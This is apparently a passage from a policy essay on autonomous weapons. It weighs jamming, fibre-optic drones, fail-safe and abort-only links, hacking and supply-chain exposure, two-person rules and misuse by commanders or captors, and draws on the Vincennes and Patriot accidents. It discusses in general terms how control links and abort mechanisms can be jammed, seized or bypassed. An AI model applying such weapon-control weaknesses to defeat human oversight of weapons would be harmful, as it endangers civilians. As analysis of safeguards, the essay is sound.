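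*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, CSIS, April 2026) concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, the V2U drone. Russia kept developing it even though it had caused civilian casualties. The evidence includes Ukrainian technical analysis of intercepted drones, which is valuable but comes from one side in the war. Kryzhanivska (2026) wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. The Kyiv strike is evidence only of autonomous guidance, which is a separate ability from choosing targets without an operator.

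Around the same time, Bondar said that technology for drones needing little or no human intervention still fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. The figures from Ukraine are strong evidence for automating the final approach, but they provide much less evidence about whether software can choose targets well.

Armies also respond to jamming by finding other links. Ukrainian air force officials reported in 2026 that Russia was increasingly using mobile networks to keep its long-range drones under direct operator control during large attacks (Atlantic Council, *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia's upgraded jet drones*). But an army that uses a link owned by someone else depends on that service. In October 2026, disruptions to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, threatened Ukraine's progress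 in intercepting jet-powered drones (Euronews, *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress*, 2026).

None of these solutions lasts long. An Estonian team found that a device it had carefully tuned for drones was obsolete within three months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. The team then developed optical navigation that lets a drone continue its mission when an enemy has jammed all its radio and satellite-navigation links.

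### Fibre-optic drones

Some drones replace the radio link with a very thin glass fibre that unwinds as they fly. The fibre carries pictures to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio jamming has no effect on it, and an enemy can't take over the drone by radio if it has no radio receiver. The pilot can see the target until impact and can turn away in the last second, as the F-15E crew did. Both Russia and Ukraine have used such drones widely since 2024.

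The cable limits where the drone can go. Ranges of 10 to 20 kilometres are common, and longer spools use up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries. The fibre can snag on a tree or break, and then the pilot loses the drone. Enemy soldiers can sometimes follow the fibre back towards the crew. A cable would be useless for a Hornet flying 100 miles, and hundreds of trailing cables would be a nuisance in any large attack.

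Within those limits, fibre-optic drones let an army defeat radio jamming at short range and keep a person in control of the whole attack. This weakens the claim that jamming leaves an army no alternative to autonomy. The argument for autonomy is stronger for distant targets, undersea weapons and attacks with more drones than pilots.

### What a weapon does when it loses contact

Designers of a weapon with a radio link have to assume that the link will sometimes fail. Scharre distinguishes three rules for what the weapon may do when this happens. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already authorised, and can defend itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A "fail-dangerous" weapon has the same restriction on attacks but may use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" weapon may also attack new targets that nobody has authorised.

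Suppose a drone is searching for rocket launchers under a veto rule, so that it attacks unless its supervisor objects. If it is fail-deadly, it can still attack after losing the link, so an enemy who jams the link makes it fully autonomous at a moment the enemy chooses, perhaps as it passes over a town. Ordinary interference could do the same by accident. If the drone is fail-safe, it won't attack without the link, so the enemy will jam it whenever possible to protect the launchers.

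Soldiers therefore have a good reason to dislike fail-safe weapons, and Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes be less risky for friendly forces. A ship's gun would be a poor defence if it stopped firing at missiles whenever a console lost its connection, but a fail-deadly rule is much harder to justify for a drone that hunts lorries.

Another option is to make the drone's permission to attack depend on regular contact. The supervisor's station might renew it every two minutes, and it would lapse if no renewal arrived. Jamming could then stop an attack but could not turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one. This improves on the early expiry described in the previous section because the commander can extend the mission as long as the link works.

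### When a link does more good than harm

A simple calculation shows when the link is worth its risk. It reduces expected harm if

*w* × *r* × *H* > *c* × *K*

Here *w* is the chance that a mission would lead to a wrongful attack, *r* is the chance that someone would use the link to stop that attack in time, and *H* is the harm the attack would cause. On the other side, *c* is the chance of a harmful takeover through the link, and *K* is the harm the takeover would cause.

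Suppose *w* is 0.01, *c* is 0.001 and the two harms are equal. In 10,000 missions, the weapon would make about 100 wrongful attacks without a link, and adding the link would allow about 10 harmful takeovers. The link therefore reduces total harm only if operators can stop more than 10% of the wrongful attacks (*r* > 0.1). If they can stop 30%, the link prevents about 30 attacks and allows about 10 takeovers. If they can stop only 5%, it prevents about 5 attacks and still allows about 10 takeovers.

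| Chance of a timely abort (*r*) | Harm from a takeover (*K*) | Harm prevented in 10,000 missions | Harm caused in 10,000 missions | Does the link help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Equal to *H* | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.05 | Equal to *H* | 5 | 10 | No |
| 0.30 | Five times *H* | 30 | 50 | No |
| 0.05 | One tenth of *H* | 5 | 1 | Yes |

The table measures harm in units of one wrongful attack. In the third row, an enemy uses a stolen weapon to do more damage than the weapon would have done by mistake. In the last row, the link can carry only an order to stop, so an enemy who seizes it can waste the weapon but can't aim it at anyone.

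*r* depends on how likely the link is to work when the operator needs it, and how likely the operator is to notice the mistake and act in time. If the link works 80% of the time and operators catch half the mistakes when it does, *r* is 0.4. If jamming means the link works only 20% of the time, *r* falls to 0.1, and the link does as much harm as good. An enemy can therefore make the link not worth having by jamming it, without taking over a weapon.

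The hardest number to find is *c*, because the confirmed cases are too few and too different to give a rate, and armies have reasons to keep successful attacks secret. Even an army that knew its past rate could not assume that rate would hold against a more capable enemy. The calculation therefore can't show whether links are safe in general, but it does show that anyone who wants to remove a link to prevent hacking also has to estimate how often people would have used it to prevent a mistake.

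### Destroying a missile after launch

Nuclear planners had the same argument decades ago. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union should be able to destroy their own missiles in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Frankel noted that safety officers could already destroy missiles on test flights, but nobody could destroy one carrying a nuclear warhead. Yet the two countries had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to render such a weapon harmless or destroy it.

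In his scheme, satellites or radar would report a launch to a control centre, where people with authority over launches would decide whether it was legitimate. If it wasn't, the centre would send a code by satellite to the missile, which would destroy itself in space. The owner would also tell the threatened country where to look. Disarming the warhead would be cheaper and technically simpler, but a government watching a missile approach would want proof that it was no longer dangerous before deciding not to retaliate.

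The US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had rejected this kind of mechanism. Its commander, Thomas Power, feared that people who knew how the mechanism worked could use it to disable the weapons. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* reports that the writer Eric Schlosser attributed the refusal to concern that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. Even a small *c* seemed intolerable because a deterrent is worthless if the enemy can switch it off.

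Frankel answered that the code could be a random 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of guessing the code. He also proposed measures against spies stealing it. For leaders who were still worried, he proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism once they had irrevocably decided to attack. The mechanism would remain active in peacetime and in a crisis, when an unauthorised launch was the main worry. During an intended attack it would be off, so an enemy could not exploit it.

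This is a good answer to the fear that someone will guess the number, but a less complete answer to hacking, because an intruder might instead find a flaw in the receiver or its software. Retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted were uncomfortable with the scheme mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable.

Frankel also considered whether a president who could recall missiles might launch them too readily. He thought the history of the previous 40 years made this unlikely. For ordinary autonomous weapons, however, the temptation seems quite realistic. A commander who is unsure about an area may launch anyway, assuming that the supervisor can abort. The link would then increase *w*, the chance of a wrongful attack, which would offset some of its benefit.

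The disable code is poorly suited to a weapon that searches for targets. Frankel wanted it to correct a launch that should never have happened, so it was no longer needed once leaders confirmed the launch. A searching weapon can make its worst mistake two hours after a proper launch, so switching off the link at launch would remove the protection before it was needed.

### Comparing three designs

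Frankel's system is an abort-only link, which lets an operator stop a weapon but not steer it. It is a compromise between full remote control and no link.

| Design | What an operator can do after launch | What jamming does | What an enemy gains by seizing the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full remote control | Steer, fire, redirect or stop | Leaves the operator unable to see or command the weapon | A weapon to use against new targets |
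| Abort-only link | Stop the weapon | Blocks the order to stop, unless loss of contact also ends the permission to attack | The power to stop attacks, perhaps many at once |
| No link, with self-deactivation | Nothing | Has no effect on control, but may disrupt navigation | Nothing, because there is no link to seize |

An abort order also needs very little data. Frankel calculated that a satellite transmitter with a peak power of 12 watts, orbiting 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the earth, could send a missile 160 bits per second. Live video at 4 million bits per second would need 25,000 times the power if nothing else changed. A short message is easier to repeat and protect against interference, so it may get through when video does not.

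The operator still needs a reason to send a stop order. In Kosovo the picture showed the church, and an abort button would have been useless without it. A practical design might therefore send pictures back on one channel and accept only a stop order on another. An enemy who interfered with the pictures could mislead or blind the operator but could not redirect the weapon.

Scharre explains why steering may be unnecessary. The F-15E crew guided the weapon, judged whether the attack was justified, and stopped it when circumstances turned out to be different. A satellite-guided bomb with an abort link would not need the crew to guide it, but they could still do the other two if they could see the target area in time. Engineers can thus remove much of the operator's physical control while keeping the most valuable part, the ability to judge an attack and stop it.

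Having no link makes most sense when an abort would rarely come in time. Scharre gives the HARM a flight time of about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. In a few minutes, a supervisor has little chance to discover that a HARM's target is wrong. Over two and a half hours, a ceasefire might begin or a hospital convoy might enter the area, so being able to call off a Harpy would be much more useful. Self-deactivation and the other built-in limits reduce the harm from a mistake, but they don't let an operator act on new information.

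Full remote control is easiest to justify when the link is hard to attack, as with a fibre-optic cable, or when a person has to keep judging a changing scene. Scharre expected capable armies to have jam-resistant links, but with limited range and bandwidth. Controllers in nearby aircraft or vehicles could use these links to approve targets while uncrewed weapons flew ahead. This costs more and puts the controllers in greater danger than working from an office thousands of kilometres away.

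### What an enemy can attack without the link

Scharre considered the proposal to cut the link for fear of hacking and called it "a strange choice". Cutting the link removes one route for hackers, but malicious software can still reach the weapon's computer during maintenance, in a software update or in a supplier's component. An enemy who knows what the weapon is programmed to detect can also deceive its sensors without gaining access to the computer.

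Suppliers may learn a great deal even if they do nothing malicious. In an interview with Independence Avenue Media on 28 October 2026, Bondar said that nearly 70% of the components in Russian weapons, including the Geran long-range drones, came from abroad. Ukrainian manufacturers also buy parts in China. In her view, Chinese suppliers learn from the orders which components are in demand and what changes the buyers want. This is evidence of exposure, not sabotage, and cutting a radio link would not reduce that exposure.

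Scharre argued that fully autonomous weapons might be slightly less likely to fall under an enemy's control, but that the consequences would be much worse if they did, because nobody could take back control. He expected that keeping a link to the operator would usually be better. His argument is persuasive if the link would still work on a compromised weapon, but it might not. Defense One notes that software "kill switches" help only if communications remain open and the system still responds to commands. Malicious software that can change a target list may also be able to make the weapon ignore an abort order.

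The stop mechanism should therefore be separate from the targeting computer, with its own receiver and the power to cut the weapon's guidance or arming circuit. Guns on ships and bases have a simpler safeguard because their crews sit beside them, use wired connections and can physically disable them. An army that moves the same gun to an unattended site and supervises it by radio loses this safeguard, even if the operator's screen looks the same.

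#### Failures across a whole fleet

Identical weapons can also fail together. Suppose an army launches 500 drones, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If the failures are independent, about five drones will fail in a typical operation, and the chance that even 20 will fail is tiny. If instead all 500 share a flaw, and something triggers it in every drone in 1% of operations, the average is still five failures per operation, but all 500 drones will attack the wrong targets in about one operation in 100 and none will in the rest.

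Hacking can produce the second pattern, and so can a bug, a bad update or unusual weather. An army that looked only at the average, or at its first 50 successful operations, could easily miss the danger. Scharre therefore wants armies to consider the total damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed at once. People make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same one.

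A commander can limit the harm from a shared flaw by launching ten drones first and checking the results. If the flaw appears, it causes ten wrongful attacks instead of 500. Using different software in different groups of drones would also help, although it would multiply the testing and updating. An abort link helps if it lets a supervisor stop the remaining drones after the first reports of trouble. But if one code stops every drone, an enemy who steals it can end the whole attack, so each group needs its own code.

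#### People as a barrier

Scharre compares a person who authorises each attack to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Even if the person can't prevent the first failure, the pause before the next attack gives people a chance to see what has happened. People can also reject an order that makes no sense. A soldier told to attack his own base will probably suspect an error or an enemy trick, but a weapon may accept the coordinates.

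Scharre's main example is the Patriot system, which shot down friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People were involved in both decisions and failed to prevent the shoot-downs, but they could then stop the system and keep the same fault from causing many more deaths. Scharre thinks a version without people might have shot down more aircraft. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible because at least one of the faults could have recurred. The day after a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. The people in the system had evidently contained the problem without solving it.

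C-RAM, a later American system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs, gives people a clearer role as a safeguard. Its computer tracks the incoming rounds, aims the gun and marks sectors around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. Before authorising each engagement, an operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The operator does not directly control the aim, so the system keeps a machine's precision.

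Such a check works only if the operator has independent information. If forty operators see the same false picture from a hacked computer, they may well all make the same mistake, despite their differences in temperament and experience. A second sensor, a radio call to the pilot or a look out of the window would give them something to compare with the screen.

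## Misuse by operators, commanders and captors

People can misuse a weapon without hacking it. Suppose an army unit has a crate of drones that search for rocket launchers. An operator who has just lost a friend might send one to attack a farmhouse, against orders. A commander might order the unit to attack a village market. A militia might overrun the position and take the drones. A safeguard that prevents one of these misuses may not prevent the others.

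### Which safeguard stops whom

An authorisation code keeps a weapon inert until someone enters it, and ideally someone other than the operator holds the code. A two-person rule requires two people to act together. Anti-tamper features block attempts to open or alter the weapon, or disable it when someone tries. Fixed target limits keep the weapon from attacking anything outside a set category. Logs record who gave which instruction and what the weapon then did.

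| Safeguard | Operator who exceeds orders | Commander who gives unlawful orders | Thief or captor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation code | Works if someone else holds the code | Weak, since the commander can usually get it | Works until the captor obtains a code |
| Two-person rule | Works unless both people agree to the misuse | Works only if one of them refuses | No use once the weapon is gone |
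| Anti-tamper features | Stop the operator altering the limits | Weak, since technicians can make the change on orders | Work, or at least cause delay |
| Fixed target limits | Rule out some targets | Work if the commander can't change them | Rule out some targets |
| Logs | Deter, and help investigators | Work only if someone outside the command sees them | Little use |

Commanders are the hardest to stop, because the people who hold the codes and maintain the weapons usually answer to them. The United States said its required safeties and anti-tamper mechanisms should guard against, among other dangers, attempts by unauthorised individuals to fire a weapon. A commander's unlawful order is a different problem, because the people who would carry it out are authorised to fire the weapon.

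### Always and never

The most elaborate safeguards of this kind protect nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, an American nuclear weapon must "always" detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and "never" at any other time. A coded lock called a permissive action link helps meet the second requirement. According to War on the Rocks, the warhead can't arm without the right code, which protects it mainly in transit and storage.

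The two demands conflict because a lock meant to prevent unauthorized use can also prevent authorized use, since the code may not arrive or the lock may break. When American officials were considering locks for nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness. Engineers first called the devices "prescribed action links", then renamed them "permissive action links" in the hope that a less restrictive name would appease the military. A June 1962 memorandum listed in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* is titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO".

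An army may also weaken its own locks if it worries more about being unable to fire than about unauthorized firing. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that until 1977 the checklists for American land-based missiles had crews confirm a code of eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile. Both statements could be true, since nobody launched those missiles in war.

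Governments have balanced the two demands differently at different times. According to War on the Rocks, a preference for "always" could, in extreme cases, lead to a "dead hand" system, which would launch missiles even if the country's leaders were dead. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order of 5 August, requires features that allow timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying" unauthorised detonation. It acknowledges that nobody can guarantee prevention. Delay still helps because it gives guards time to recover a stolen weapon.

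Two-person rules raise the same conflict. The Department of Defense requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task and be able to notice if the other does something wrong. Officials screen them by investigating their backgrounds, checking their health and personnel files, and interviewing them, and then re-evaluate them periodically.

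Suppose each person has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse a weapon and a 95% chance of being available to carry out a lawful order. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats people as independent of one another.

| Rule | Chance that enough people would join in misuse | Chance that the weapon works when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 1% | 95% |
| Two people must both act | 0.01% | 90% |
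| Any two of three must act | 0.03% | 99% |

Requiring two people to act makes misuse a hundred times less likely, but nearly doubles the chance that the weapon doesn't work when needed. Adding a third person, and letting any two of the three act, makes both problems less likely than with a single operator, but requires more staff and equipment. The low figures for misuse no longer hold if the three people share a grievance, or if one commander gives them all the same unlawful order.

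The right balance for an autonomous weapon depends on its job. A crew with 24 seconds to stop a missile can't wait for a code, so Phalanx has to lean towards "always". It is also bolted to a warship, so it would be hard to steal. A drone that hunts launchers can usually wait a minute before take-off, and soldiers carry it to places where an enemy may capture it, so its designers can lean towards "never". But no army can assign two vetted guards to each of several million drones, so the drones would have to rely much more on built-in locks.

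A lock also gives no protection after an authorised person has opened it. War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises nuclear use, and argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch is worse after a first limited strike. Similarly, a code that an operator enters at take-off does not restrain a drone during the next two hours.

### Arkin's argument and the survey of 2006

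Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wanted to build restraint into the weapon itself. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argued that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. Several of his reasons bear on misuse. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Its designers can leave out the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report abuses, which might deter some abuse.

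*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) described a prototype "governor" that compares a proposed action with a stored set of constraints. If the governor has to intervene, it warns the operator about a possible infraction and notifies the planning software, which can look for another course of action. The US Army Research Office gave Arkin $300,000 over three years for his work on lethal robots, though *Communications of the ACM* reported that it was unclear whether the military would ever use the system.

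To show how far soldiers fall short, Arkin relied on Mental Health Advisory Team IV's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). The team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 US soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between late August and early October 2006. Arkin reproduced these results:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve to be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
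| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |
| Said that they had mistreated noncombatants | About 10% | About 10% |

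JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reported that more than a third of the troops surveyed thought the military should allow torture to save a comrade or to obtain important information about insurgents. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that misconduct also became more frequent as stress increased.

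These figures are good evidence that training and orders don't reliably prevent abuse. They are much weaker evidence about machines, because the survey didn't study any. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the team asked about ethical behaviour, for the first time in these surveys, so that the Army could improve its training. The Department of Defense's reply to Congress, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), also covered ethics training. Better training, shorter tours and better leadership might reduce the same abuses without any new weapon.

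The survey's measure of mistreatment is also a poor basis for comparing troops with autonomous weapons. It covered unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant, or unnecessarily damaging property. A missile can't commit some of these acts, such as kicking, and the 10% figure doesn't measure how often troops unlawfully killed people. Hostile attitudes also don't always lead to mistreatment, and far more troops held harsh views than admitted harsh acts. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, but this seems inconsistent with the 10% who admitted mistreatment, unless she meant torture in particular.

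Even the link with anger supports only part of Arkin's case. Suppose a third of the troops were very angry and twice as likely as the rest to mistreat someone. If 10% of all troops mistreated someone, the rate would be 15% among the angry and 7.5% among the others. If anger caused the whole difference, calming everyone would reduce the overall rate to 7.5%, leaving three quarters of the abuse. A machine would also lack the soldiers' other motives, but the survey can't show how a machine would behave.

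Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes revenge and recklessness, which a machine might avoid, but also ethnic cleansing, profit, punishment and strategic advantage. He observed that these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence, but a commander who shares them can still set the weapon's targets. Arkin acknowledged that the work was very preliminary and that "daunting problems" remained, including telling combatants from noncombatants and turning the law into rules that a machine can apply.

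### Unlawful orders without soldiers to refuse them

Programmed limits move power from the operator to whoever writes them. Suppose the governor's constraints forbid attacks on civilians, but a government classifies every adult man in a rebel district as a fighter. The software will then allow attacks on all of them. The constraints restrain the government too if it can't change them without an outside body's agreement, but few governments would give outsiders that power over their weapons.

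An unlawful order can also do far more harm when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose a massacre requires 100 soldiers, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 87%. If three operators with the same odds of refusing could do it with a fleet of drones, that chance would fall to about 6%. The real difference may be smaller because soldiers influence one another, but the drone operators would have less opportunity to see the victims.

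One refusal can save lives. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and fleeing villagers, helped evacuate some of the villagers, and reported the killing to his superiors. He could do this because he was there and saw what was happening.

Refusal often fails, though. In Human Rights Watch's *No Blood, No Foul*, an American interrogator in Iraq described complaining with colleagues to a colonel about the abuse of detainees. Two military lawyers then spent a couple of hours showing them slides arguing that the treatment was necessary and legal, and the abuse continued. The 2006 survey also suggests that many troops would keep quiet about a comrade's crime. An automatic log might therefore expose some abuses that people would hide, if the commander who ordered them doesn't control the log. But it can't replace a person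 who refuses, because it helps mainly after the victims are dead.

### Mercy within the law

A soldier who can refuse an unlawful order can also decline to kill someone whom the law allows him to kill. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues that this freedom is a strong reason to object to autonomous weapons, even assuming they could obey IHL as well as people or better. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but never require them, so a person always has a choice. A weapon that attacks whenever its rules allow could replace the selective use of lawful force with constant use of all the force the law permits.

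Their main illustration comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer discussed in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. He admitted he was a poor shot, but said he held his fire partly because of the trousers. The man no longer looked like a "Fascist" to him, only a fellow creature. Shooting him would have been lawful. The legal scholar Christof Heyns described such moments as lawful but awful.

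Shany and Shereshevsky based their argument on a soldier's ability to choose, whatever the motive, rather than on compassion, because soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. A soldier might decide not to fire, even on a whim, so the target can hope to live. Both scholars regarded this possibility as part of human dignity, for the soldier and the target.

Arkin's paper unintentionally supplies some support by citing interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since seriously doubted the research behind the 15% figure. If it is even roughly right, many soldiers held back when the law allowed them to shoot, and machines in their place would have fired.

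The argument is strongest for a weapon that targets people and replaces someone who would have seen them. It is much weaker for Phalanx, which fires at missiles, or for a weapon that replaces artillery, since a gunner shelling a trench doesn't see the people in it. An officer who approves fifty of an AI system's recommended targets in an hour is also unlikely to learn anything about any of them that might prompt mercy. That officer would still meet the standard proposed by Shany and Shereshevsky, who argued that soldiers who defer to an AI system's recommendation keep their agency as long as they can formally override it.

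They conceded that if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering, that could outweigh the loss of choice. They also conceded that programmers might make a weapon hold back where the law allows force, which would weaken the argument, although that restraint would itself be programmed. A commander can already impose a crude form of restraint by limiting the number of attacks, but the limit won't distinguish the man holding up his trousers from any other target.

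### Theft and diversion

A thief, like a hacker, can use an autonomous weapon more easily than a remotely piloted one, unless the autonomous weapon has locks. Codes that expire would help. If each code worked for one day, a stolen drone would soon be useless, but a friendly unit that had lost contact with headquarters would also soon be unable to use its drones.

Diversion is harder to prevent than theft because a government that buys weapons legally also receives the codes and training. It can later use the weapons on protesters or pass them to an allied militia. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warned that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons designed to target people, and that these weapons could spread beyond armed conflict to criminals and terrorists. Police might also use them, although human rights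 law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The warning is based on experience with other weapons, not on a documented case of a diverted autonomous weapon, but nothing about autonomy suggests that these weapons would be an exception.

The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that people's presence can trigger, and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its main concern was to protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, but these limits would also make diversion less dangerous. A police force could use a weapon that recognises people against a crowd without modifying it, but would find one that homes only on military radars nearly useless for that purpose. The limits depend on how well the software is protected against changes, because a captor with skilled engineers and plenty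 of time may be able to replace it.

### Which misuse gets less likely

Giving operators less physical control reduces impulsive misuse. An operator who can't steer a drone after launch can't turn it towards a farmhouse in a moment of rage. The benefit is greatest if someone else must approve the launch and the operator can't alter the target limits, since otherwise an angry operator can choose the wrong target before launch.

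Giving soldiers less physical control over weapons also makes unlawful orders more dangerous, because fewer people have to carry them out and fewer are in a position to refuse. It also helps captors who lack skilled crews, unless the weapon has locks and target limits that they can't remove. An army with disciplined commanders and exhausted troops might therefore benefit, but people living under a government that plans atrocities would lose the protection of soldiers who might refuse. A weapon may also outlast the government that bought it and be used by its successor.

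An abort-only link partly avoids this conflict because it lets an operator call off an attack but gives him little power to misuse the weapon. He might spare the man with the trousers or stop an attack on a market, but he might also let a real launcher escape, out of disloyalty or mistaken pity. The link also doesn't restrain a commander who can order the operator out of the room.

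## Operator error compared with machine error

An operator can kill the wrong people by mistake. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis combat system had recorded its sensor data, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the crew's reports with that record.

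| | What the crew reported or remembered | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising throughout, to 12,950 feet at missile launch |
| Speed | Increasing, to 445 knots | About 385 knots at launch |
| Identification code | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used | Only a code of the kind that airliners transmit |
| Route | Veering into an attack position | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from the centre line |

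The wrong code came from the ship's "identification friend or foe" equipment (IFF), which sends a radio query and reads the coded reply from an aircraft's transponder. An operator selected the airliner on his screen, but for about 90 seconds his equipment kept receiving signals from the area around Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the wrong code. The operator announced an F-14, and almost everyone in the control room accepted this, though one officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft.

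The altitude error is stranger, because a petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending when his own console would have shown it climbing. By the end he was reportedly yelling. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. He may also have confused range with altitude. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking his own console, and the large shared screens could not show altitude in real time.

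The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks. He had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away. The aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings.

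Aegis did not recommend the attack. None of its automatic alerts went off, and one of its rules for labelling aircraft as assumed enemies applied only to objects flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. The investigating officer concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that altitude alone would have settled the question, because the aircraft was still approaching, still silent, and low enough to attack. Crowe was right that a climbing aircraft could be hostile, but the captain would have had a much weaker case for firing if he had known that the aircraft was climbing and that it had sent only a civilian-type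 code.

The American military inquiry found no culpable conduct by the crew and said that Iran shared responsibility. It did not have the airliner's flight recorders or wreckage.

The case is good evidence that people under stress can misread a machine that is working properly. It is weaker evidence that a fully automatic Aegis would not have shot down the airliner, because that depends on the rules it would have followed. American commanders in the Gulf had told their ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Software that applied that label and had an instruction to fire at anything that kept approaching without responding would probably have fired too.

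### Mistakes before and during an attack

Cummings's paper in Technology and Society discusses two other accidents. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

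In her other case, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake, so a more accurate bomb would still have hit the embassy.

The two cases illustrate her distinction between fixed targets and moving or unexpected ones. She thought a machine could attack fixed targets once people had checked them, but that people should still identify the others, despite errors like these.

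### The Patriot attacks of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the machine made the first mistake. On the night of 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot the Tornado down, killing both airmen.

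The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the mistake to several earlier decisions. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, when it could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado fitted this definition. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, so it gave no encrypted reply. It might have replied to a simpler, unencrypted query, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

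The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting a little longer might therefore have saved the aircraft.

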